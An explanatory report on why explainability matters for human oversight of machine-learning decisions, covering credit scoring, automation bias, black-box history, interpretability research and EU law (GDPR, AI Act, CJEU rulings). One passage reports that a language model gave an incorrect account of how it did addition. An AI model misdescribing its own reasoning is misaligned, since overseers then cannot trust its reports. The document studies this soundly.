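# Explainability as a requirement for human oversight of machine learning decisions

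## How people oversee machine decisions and what an explanation is meant to add

Explainability in machine learning is the degree to which people can get an account of how a system arrived at its outputs. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use learned models to score loan applicants, flag tumours, rank candidates and sort benefit claims. These models make mistakes, so laws and official guidelines call for people to oversee them. According to many of these texts and much of the research literature, a person can oversee a model only if someone can explain its decisions. Whether that is true depends on both the model and the person.

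### From a case to a decision

A learned model is a formula whose numbers come from past data rather than from a programmer. To predict default, a bank starts with records of old loans, each listing facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's predictions fit those records as closely as possible. The bank then enters the same kinds of facts about a new applicant, and the formula returns a score, often a probability.

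The bank, model and applicant in the following example are invented. The model uses three facts: D, the applicant's debt ratio in percent; M, the number of missed payments; and J, the number of months in the current job. It combines them into a quantity z, the log-odds of default:

z = −3.0 + 0.03D + 0.7M − 0.01J

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and z, the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians like log-odds because they can take any value, so adding up contributions never produces an impossible probability. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum back into a probability. The applicant has a debt ratio of 45 percent, one missed payment and 40 months in the job.

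| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −3.00 |
| Debt ratio (D) | 45 | +1.35 |
| Missed payments (M) | 1 | +0.70 |
| Months in job (J) | 40 | −0.40 |
| Total | | −1.35 |

(The debt term and the total are the same size by coincidence.) A z of −1.35 gives a default probability of 0.206. The bank refuses any loan with a default probability above 0.20, so it narrowly refuses this one.

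That cut-off is the decision threshold. Someone at the bank chose it, whereas the other numbers come from the training data. A threshold of 0.20 suits a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because the expected loss and expected gain are equal at that probability of default. At a threshold of 0.21, the same applicant with the same score would get the loan. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use a similar credit-scoring example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, and note that an applicant who hears only that some figure missed a threshold may not know who set the threshold or why they chose that value.

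A neural network can do the same job with thousands or billions of learned numbers in place of four. The bank still enters the facts, gets a score and compares it with a threshold. But nobody can look at the learned numbers and see what each one does. People call such a model a black box because they know its inputs and outputs, but its inner workings are hidden from them or beyond their understanding.

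### The person who oversees

*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives a workable definition of human oversight: at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its definition draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a team of lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists.

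At the invented bank, monitoring might mean tracking how many applications the model rejects each week. Evaluating means opening the file containing the 0.206 and asking whether a refusal is right. Intervening means granting the loan anyway or taking the model out of service. The overseer is the person who does these things, not the applicant, who may also want an explanation but for a different purpose, such as an appeal.

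Overseers can have different roles in a decision. A loan officer who must sign every refusal before it takes effect is usually called "in the loop". A supervisor who can stop refusals before they go out automatically at midnight is "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these roles by their causal effect instead of their position. No decision is issued without the officer's contribution, while decisions are issued by default unless the supervisor steps in. A manager who reads last month's refusals and orders changes to the model is also on the loop, but changing the model does nothing for last month's applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, which would include the committee that chose 0.20.

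Baum and Laux hold that only the switch role is oversight in the strict sense. A gatekeeper is part of the process and can therefore lose the distance that supervision needs, although they allow that one person may hold both roles. The EDPS definition is broader, so an officer who signs each case meets it if they really evaluate the case and can refuse. From here on, "overseer" covers both roles. The concern behind the narrower usage still applies, because an officer who clicks "confirm" on every file is necessary to each decision but may be overseeing none of them.

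One way this happens is through what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey link the bias to complacency and treat attention as central to both. When the system is wrong and the person accepts its output, the result is over-reliance. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, even if they sign off on the decision.

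An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites this figure as a reason for concern, but it does not by itself prove automation bias, because officers who checked every case against a very good system would also agree with it most of the time.

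Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and the intention to reduce risk. Explanations bear directly on the need for knowledge, though Sterz and colleagues say only that explainability measures could "arguably" improve what the overseer knows.

### Explanation, interpretability, justification and reproducibility

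An explanation is an account of how or why a model produced a given output, such as the table of contributions above for the refused loan. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. It concerns the model as a whole and depends on the reader, so a new loan officer may not be able to follow the bank's formula even though a statistician can at a glance.

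A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or permissible under a stated norm, regardless of what produced the decision. Tajouri and colleagues also distinguish how a system reached a decision from why the decision is acceptable, but they make justification depend on whether the recipient finds the reasons convincing. The stated norm is the safer standard for oversight, because people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and procedure, within a stated tolerance. For the loan, that could mean getting 0.206 again on a second run, to three decimal places.

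Interpretability can be present without the other properties. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant using the short formula, but the debt ratio came from a live data feed that has since changed, and nobody kept a copy. The model is interpretable, because anyone at the bank can read it. But nobody has explained this refusal or given a reason why the bank may refuse such applicants, and nobody can compute the 0.206 again.

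Suppose instead that a neural network produces the same 0.206 from the same lost inputs, and a software tool identifies the debt ratio as the factor that did most to raise the score. The bank can now explain the output, but no one can read the model, and the bank still has no reason for the refusal and no way to reproduce the score. In a second case, the bank lacks the tool's explanation but has a written policy against lending to people whose debt ratio is above 40 percent, and the applicant's own papers show 45 percent. The refusal is justified under the policy, even though no one can understand the network or reproduce the score. In a third case, the bank has neither the explanation nor the policy, but it has archived the network and its inputs. Any clerk can rerun the case and get 0.206 every time, without knowing how the network produces the number or whether the refusal is fair.

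Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) would object to that last case. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, they argue that reproducible workflows need some interpretability so that scientists can understand each other's work. This is true for a physicist who rebuilds an analysis from a published description, but a clerk who reruns the same system on the same archived file doesn't need that understanding.

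Their review also shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether people can connect that structure with what they know of the field. In this usage, the bank's formula is already interpretable, and it becomes explainable once someone relates the 0.7 for a missed payment to what lenders know about borrowers. A model therefore cannot be explainable unless it is at least partly interpretable. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) nearly reverses the two meanings. There, a person interprets a model by considering the model alone, and explainability methods present information about it that would otherwise stay hidden, so they are most needed for models that people cannot read. Tajouri and colleagues report that other authors treat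 the two words as synonyms, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) repeats an older complaint that "interpretability" names several aims that do not fit together. From here on, this report uses the words much as Leblanc does. A model is interpretable if a person can follow it, an explanation is an account of an output, and explainability is the availability of such accounts.

Leblanc writes that interpretability brings "clarity, not a guarantee". A person can read a model's formula without knowing what the data behind it look like. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that yield nearly the same fitted line but look entirely different when plotted. Similarly, the bank's formula does not show whether the 0.7 was estimated from fifty borrowers or fifty thousand.

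### How an explanation is supposed to help

Suppose a clerk had copied the missed payment from another customer's record by mistake. With M = 0, z falls to −2.05 and the probability of default to 0.114, so the bank would lend. An overseer who sees only "0.206, refuse" has no particular reason to check the payment history, but one who also sees the table notices that a single missed payment added 0.70 to z, checks it, finds the mistake and grants the loan.

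This is the most persuasive case for explanation, and it depends on four conditions. The explanation must be true to the model, the overseer must understand it, it must reveal an error, and the overseer must act. Parts of this argument appear in the literature. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises models by Langer et al. and Hoffman et al. in which explanatory information leads to understanding, and understanding leads to whatever goal the person has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what monitoring and intervention need in general. Relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Because all four conditions have to hold, small weaknesses add up. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others,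 all four would hold in about two out of three.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it can mislead the overseer. If a tool attributed the refusal to the applicant's short time in the job, when those 40 months actually lowered the risk score, the officer would check the employment record, find it accurate and let the refusal stand.

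People can misunderstand an explanation even when it is correct and short. A contribution of "+0.70" to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds of default, which for this applicant raises the probability from 0.114 to 0.206, or about nine percentage points. An officer might misread it as an increase of seventy percentage points.

The link from understanding to finding an error is the most disputed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness matters little. In the paper's main example, a system states that a maze has a way through and highlights the path, which a person can trace in seconds without solving the maze. Lists of influential inputs rarely allow a similar check. An officer can't tell from the values +1.35, +0.70 and −0.40 whether this applicant will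 repay. The argument is therefore convincing for errors of prediction. It fits the clerk's mistake less well, because there the explanation directed the officer to a record that could be checked, and an unfaithful explanation would have led to the wrong record.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a model reached its decision will not reveal some errors. If the applicant starts a much better-paid job next month, that fact is in none of the three inputs, so the explanation will not mention it. The EDPS says more generally that explanations tend to clarify routine operation and may not expose a system's limits in unusual cases, while their coherence can give the overseer false confidence.

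Last, the overseer has to act on the error. Policies often try to secure this by giving people permission to override the system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that many overseers already have that permission, and that most of the evidence suggests it does not improve outcomes. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers were formally allowed to change a classification. According to the EDPS, however, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser whose manager forbade them would have had to leave a wrong classification in place, even after understanding exactly why it was wrong.

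## How neural networks came to be called black boxes

The phrase "black box" came to machine learning from electrical engineering, where it described a way of working rather than a fault. An engineer who joins a filter to an amplifier has to know what each does to the signal, but can usually ignore the wiring inside. In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described circuits with two input and two output terminals using only equations for the voltages. From 1926 Wilhelm Cauer worked on designing circuits to produce a required relation between input and output. Later writers have called this work black-box analysis.

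Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *Frictions*, think the term probably began in German-speaking central Europe. Their evidence is a 1937 text by Richard Feldtkeller about "a closed box with four terminals" whose contents are not known in detail. Feldtkeller added that the box might stretch from a broadcasting antenna to a distant receiver. He was clearly describing the same idea, though he didn't call the box black. In an interview published as *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison traces the English phrase to radar work in the Second World War. At the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), amplifiers and receivers sat in black-speckled enclosures. Both accounts can be right if German engineers had the concept and the name came from the radar laboratories.

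Work on radar also led physicists to like the approach. At first they tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields throughout each copper component, but the designs changed faster than they could calculate. Radio engineers had a shortcut, which *Pragmatism at War* (Galison, 2001) illustrates with a loudspeaker. They replaced the loudspeaker on paper with a simple "equivalent circuit" that had the same inputs and outputs, so they didn't have to work out how the speaker's cardboard vibrated.

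The mathematician Norbert Wiener, also at MIT, applied this thinking to people. Anti-aircraft shells took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where it would be. Wiener's predictor recorded a plane's recent movements and extrapolated from their statistics, treating pilot and aircraft as a single mechanism, but it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. In a June 1942 letter, he placed the project in a branch of engineering where engineers decide what an instrument does between its four terminals before they consider what is in the box. Two years later, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote to him, describing the brain as a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs. Najafi and Galison report that Boring also gave him a list of 14 psychological properties to reproduce with circuits.

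### Ashby's method and its limit

In January 1951 Wiener visited the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in Bristol and talked about what he called the "problem of the black box", which Ashby wrote down in his journal. In this problem, someone has a box with unknown contents, feeds in an input, observes the output, and tries to deduce a machine that would behave the same way. By 1954 Ashby had built a box to experiment on, with four switches, four lamps and a memory, and in 1956 he devoted a textbook chapter to the subject.

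Ashby's method works on the invented bank's credit model. Suppose a loan officer cannot see the formula, only a screen that accepts the three facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. The officer first decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to record. If the officer knows nothing about the box, varying the inputs at random is as good a plan as any. The officer then logs each input with its output and checks whether the same input always gives the same output. If it doesn't, some unrecorded variable may be at work, and the officer can look for it or settle for predicting averages. His example was a chemist who gets regular results only after taking traces of chloride into account.

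The officer next looks for regularities. An extra missed payment raises the probability of default by different amounts for different applicants, but it always multiplies the odds by about two. With enough such findings, the officer can predict the screen's answer for a new applicant and may even write a formula that gives the same results.

The officer still won't know that the bank's computer uses that formula, because it might instead look up the answers in a huge table. Ashby cited Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour. He also described a heavy wheel turning in liquid on a spring, and an electrical circuit with values matched to it. If their insides were covered, no number of tests could distinguish the two machines. Ashby concluded that everything an observer can learn from a box, given the chosen inputs and outputs,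 is some rearrangement of the log. This limit matters more for explanation than for prediction, but it affects prediction too, because two mechanisms can give the same answer in every logged case but different answers for the next applicant.

The preface to the 1961 second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) distinguishes black boxes from white boxes. A black box performs a definite operation, but the observer need not know anything about its structure. An engineer builds a white box to a known plan. To imitate a black box with several white boxes, Wiener fed the same random noise into all of them, multiplied the black box's output by each white box's output, and averaged each product over time. If the white boxes' outputs are uncorrelated with one another and each has an average square of 1, each average is the weight that white box should get in the imitation. For example, if the black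 box's output is three times white box A's plus twice white box B's, the averages are 3 and 2. Feedback could set the weights automatically, and the result would behave like the black box even though, as Wiener wrote, its structure "may be vastly different".

A modern engineer would recognise this as training. Wiener used the term "white box" for the apparatus that learned, because its builder knew the parts and could read the weights. By his definition, a neural network on the bank's own server is not obviously a black box.

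In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge turned the black-box approach into a general theory, in which what is inside the box is irrelevant by definition. He separated predicting the output of a known system from working out what kind of system produced the observed outputs, a problem that often has infinitely many solutions. The cyberneticians never settled on one use of the term and disagreed about what the box was for, but they chose to study systems as black boxes. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces the concept from an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs to digital representations of the brain and then to Wiener's white boxes.

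### From method to complaint

Artificial neural networks began as an attempt to model the inside of Boring's mysterious box. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total passes a threshold. *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001) recounts what followed. Frank Rosenblatt found a rule that let a single layer of these cells learn its weights from examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that the rule did not apply to networks with several layers, and many researchers left the field. In the mid-1980s several groups independently discovered backpropagation, and a 1986 publication by Rumelhart and colleagues made it widely known. The procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers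 to find how the error depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The bank's formula is itself a network of this kind. A single layer with the right output function is mathematically the same as logistic regression, the standard statistical method that produces formulas like the one for z. Networks become harder to explain when they have "hidden" layers between input and output. The units in these layers combine the applicant's facts into intermediate quantities that no programmer chose and that may have no name.

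Neural networks puzzled researchers before they came to be called black boxes. The Conversation's *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend* describes two researchers, Cowan and Taylor, watching an early machine made of analogue "neurons" perform its task without really knowing how it did so. After 1986, many more people, especially in medicine, worked with networks they could not explain. According to Dybowski (2000), in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, the number of articles on neural networks in the Medline database rose from 2 in 1990 to 473 in 1998.

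Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt used the term in the title of a 1990 paper, *Evaluating Black-Boxes as Medical Decision Aids*, which drew on a study of neural networks. This is an early use, though there may well be earlier ones. The title presents the black box as something to evaluate, which is still close to Ashby's sense of the term. By the middle of the decade, the term had become a criticism. In Dybowski and Gant's account, a non-specialist cannot understand how the network gets from a patient's data to an output, and this makes the output unacceptable. The first claim is about the non-specialist's understanding, and the second is a judgement about what medicine should tolerate. Neither means that the network was closed to inspection, as Ashby's box was, since a hospital could print out every weight.

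Dybowski and Gant accept the first half and dispute the second. They argue that doctors already use statistical models that have done well in extensive tests, provided someone keeps monitoring their performance, and that neural networks should be held to the same standard because they are statistical models too. They grant that interpretation has uses, such as exposing an error when a model's summary contradicts known facts.

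Wyatt doubted that neural networks performed well enough to justify their obscurity. In a 1995 passage that Dybowski and Gant quote, he pointed to StatLog, a European comparison of five neural and 19 traditional methods on 22 data sets. A neural method was the most accurate on only one data set, while traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on 15, including all three medical sets. StatLog's organisers judged the networks more favourably, reporting that, when used with care, they came at or near the top in nearly all cases. Both accounts can be true because a method can often come a close second, but that is a weak reason to give up a formula that a doctor can read.

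### Turning networks into rules

Other researchers tried to remove the objection by translating networks into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then refuse". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reports a surge of papers in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle gave the field its standard classification in 1995. In their terms, "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and derive rules from its inputs and outputs, as in Ashby's procedure, but with a computer recording the data. "Decompositional" methods find a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. To do so, they assume that each unit is, in effect, either on or off.

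Researchers also learned to distinguish a rule's accuracy, or how often it is right about the world, from its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network. The bank's formula shows why fidelity is hard to keep. For applicants with one missed payment and 40 months in the job, the model refuses once the debt ratio passes 43.8 percent. A simple rule would be "if there is one missed payment and the debt ratio is at least 44 percent, refuse". But an applicant with one missed payment, a ratio of 45 percent and 44 months in the job has a default probability of 0.199, so the model lends where the rule refuses. Adding conditions would fix the rule but make it longer. With three inputs the longer rule is manageable, but with hundreds it can become as hard to follow as the network.

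José Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena went further in 1997, in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* They proved that a common type of network with one hidden layer is exactly equal to a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit becomes one rule. To join the conditions they needed a new logical operation, which combines degrees of truth a and b into

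ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

This works because the S-shaped function inside each hidden unit turns addition into exactly this operation. For example, the function converts contributions of 0.70 and 1.35 into degrees of 0.668 and 0.794. The operation combines those degrees into 0.886, which is also the function's value for the sum of the contributions, 2.05.

They answered the title's question by concluding that the networks need no longer count as black boxes, which follows if a black box is something with no logical description. But because the translation preserves everything in the network, it doesn't simplify it. A network with a thousand hidden units becomes a thousand rules, each of which may mention every input, and these rules help a doctor no more than the weights do.

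### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s. Researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model, including a neural network, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, described the project with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one data set the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

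A different program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma was no reason to send a pneumonia patient home, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had been putting pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to turn these patients away would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

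The network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the network contained. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower score. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues used a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. This model also learned the asthma pattern, but because the pattern had its own term, an expert could see and change it.

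This is a serious problem for Dybowski and Gant's defence of testing. If researchers test the model on more patients from the same hospitals, those patients will have had the same intensive care, and the asthma rule will look correct. Only a trial that changed the treatment, or a person who knew how hospitals treat asthma, could show what was wrong. Readability alone was not enough to find the error either, since someone with medical knowledge had to read the rule and disbelieve it, and the rule came from a different model. This is also a single case, reported by researchers who build readable models, but the problem is general because hospitals and banks learn from records that their own past decisions helped to shape.

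### Why visible weights can still be opaque

The complaint about black boxes conflates obstacles that call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three. First, a company or state may keep a system secret to protect its business or to stop people gaming it. Second, people who have access to the code may not be able to read it. Third, even experts with full access have trouble understanding a learned model, because it works with very many quantities at once and in a way that does not match the steps of human reasoning.

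If the invented bank hides its four-number formula from an applicant, the problem is secrecy, and disclosure would solve it. If the applicant has the formula but has never heard of log-odds, the problem is missing skill, and a statistician can help. Neither remedy would help much with a large neural network, where the problem is complexity. The medical complaint of the 1990s referred to the "non-specialist", which blurred the distinction between missing skill and complexity. Dybowski remarks that black boxes can trouble mathematically minded people less, but this is much less true when the problem is complexity rather than missing skill.

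Suppose a network that scores applicants' risk has two hidden units that respond to the debt ratio. Unit A gives zero up to a ratio of 30 percent and then rises by 1 for each further point. Unit B does the same from 50 percent. The network adds 0.05 times A to the risk score and subtracts 0.08 times B. Each extra point of debt therefore raises the score by 0.05 between 30 and 50 percent, but lowers it by 0.03 above 50 percent. No single weight shows this reversal, so a reader has to combine all the numbers to find it. That is easy with two units, but in a large network thousands of others may feed into the same score.

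Ashby's problem of many mechanisms remains even when we can see inside the network. Doubling unit A's output and halving the weight that follows it leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Because weights can change without affecting any decision, the size of a weight cannot by itself measure how much an input matters.

Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998), in *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs*, encountered this problem in a real network. An FNA, or fine-needle aspirate, is a sample of cells drawn from a lump. Their network took nine features of the cells, passed them through five hidden units and predicted whether the lump was malignant. It learned from 460 cases and did very well on others, scoring 0.98 on the measure used for the pneumonia models. A network of this design has just 56 learned numbers, including one starting value for each unit, all of which can be inspected.

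To find out which features mattered, Ohno-Machado and Bialek used an index that compares the squared weights belonging to each input with the squared weights of the whole network. Uniformity of cell size ranked highest, at 0.34, and the number of dividing cells ranked lowest, at 0.013, although an independent pathologist considered dividing cells particularly important. A logistic regression on the same cases kept dividing cells and dropped uniformity of size. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the index neither explained the features' importance nor gave researchers any insight into the model.

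The regression is an imperfect standard for judging the index. Uniformity of size predicted cancer well on its own and stopped being useful only when the other features were included, which suggests that they carried much of the same information. Two good models can then rely on different features, so an index might describe the network correctly and still disagree with the regression. But nobody could tell from the weights whether the description was correct. Later methods for attributing an output to its inputs take more account of how the network behaves, but they have their own problems with faithfulness.

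### What researchers can read inside large models

Large language models have billions of weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that took shape around 2020, try to explain such networks by examining their internal workings. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components called features, which are easier to label than the original units. One feature, for example, responds to mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

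Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Changing the original model and getting the predicted result gives evidence about its own mechanism, which no log of inputs and outputs can provide. A substitute trained to match a network, an idea that goes back to Wiener's white box, is still subject to Ashby's limit because it could give the right outputs through a different mechanism.

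The same study found that a model incorrectly described how it did addition. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to get the last digit. When asked how it had added them, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to understand the result. That is too slow for a loan officer who has many refusals to sign, though it might be practical for an investigator with one disputed case.

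In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They forced most of the weights to zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate the small set of parts that does a simple job, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models were small and needed far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

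## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

European law requires someone to explain a decision to the person it affects, and someone to equip the overseer to understand the system. People often confuse these two duties, and neither obliges a bank to trace features through its neural network. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, mainly concerns the affected person. The AI Act of 2024 covers both the affected person and the overseer. It divides the work between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it.

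| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must give | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation in charge of the personal data | Person affected | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Organisation in charge of the personal data | Person affected | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
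| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Overseer, through the deployer | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

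An organisation can meet one duty and fail the other. The invented bank could send every refused applicant a clear letter while its loan officers see only "0.206, refuse", or it could give its officers a screen that explains each score well but send applicants no explanation.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person state their view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 22 does not specify what this human overseer must understand about the model.

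Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether people could demand an explanation of the decision made about them or only a general description of the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts an influential 2017 view that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

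The word "solely" also limits these rights. If a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, Article 22 does not apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Closer review by the employee therefore weakens the applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR, even though the refusal may still depend heavily on the system's recommendation.

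Credit agencies could also argue that they only produce scores and that lenders make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German agency, argued this after a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. On 7 December 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The ruling brought many credit scores within Article 22, even when someone at another company makes the final decision, but it left room for dispute about how much reliance counts as strong.

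### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again.

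The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court had reason to want such a check, because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the phone operator had received the opposite assessment.

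The Court of Justice reasoned that Article 15(1)(h) mainly exists so that people can use their rights under Article 22(3), and that they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore derived "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. By reading the binding article in the light of Recital 71, the Court largely settled the old dispute for decisions that fall under Article 22.

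The court then held, in paragraph 59, that a company cannot comply merely by communicating a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The invented bank's formula has only four learned numbers, so it is hardly complex, but a letter containing nothing else would probably fail the same test, because most applicants could not follow it. The judgment does not forbid including a formula alongside an explanation, and a statistician helping the applicant might want it.

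Under paragraph 61, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used, however complex the calculation was. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand how the company used the data. A lender with a large neural network therefore owes an explanation just as a lender with a short formula does, though it has much more trouble producing a true one. The Court did not specify what a company should do if it cannot give an explanation that is both understandable and faithful to the calculation.

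It did suggest, in paragraph 62, that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The bank could tell its applicant that it would have lent if the debt ratio had been 43 percent instead of 45, if there had been no missed payment, or if the applicant had been in the job for 44 months instead of 40, with the other facts unchanged in each case. An applicant who had never missed a payment would know at once what to dispute. The bank can work out these changes by hand for a formula this short, but for a network it needs a search procedure, which has its own complications.

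But the letter gives the applicant little help in challenging the threshold of 0.20, because it shows how to get under the threshold without giving a reason for setting it there. The Court's phrase "procedure and principles" might cover that choice, but its suggestion about varying the data does not. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate here. It calls for a broad reading of "explanation" and for "justifiable AI", meaning systems that help people find the legal rationale or supporting evidence for a result. This proposal about what the law should come to mean goes further than the judgment.

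The words "actually applied" also amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. The Court held that if CK's real profile differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one. The Court did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores to check the explanation against. If a company believes that an answer would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where a trade secret was at stake, but the Court found that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance. CK may therefore have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation is true.

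### What the overseer must be able to understand

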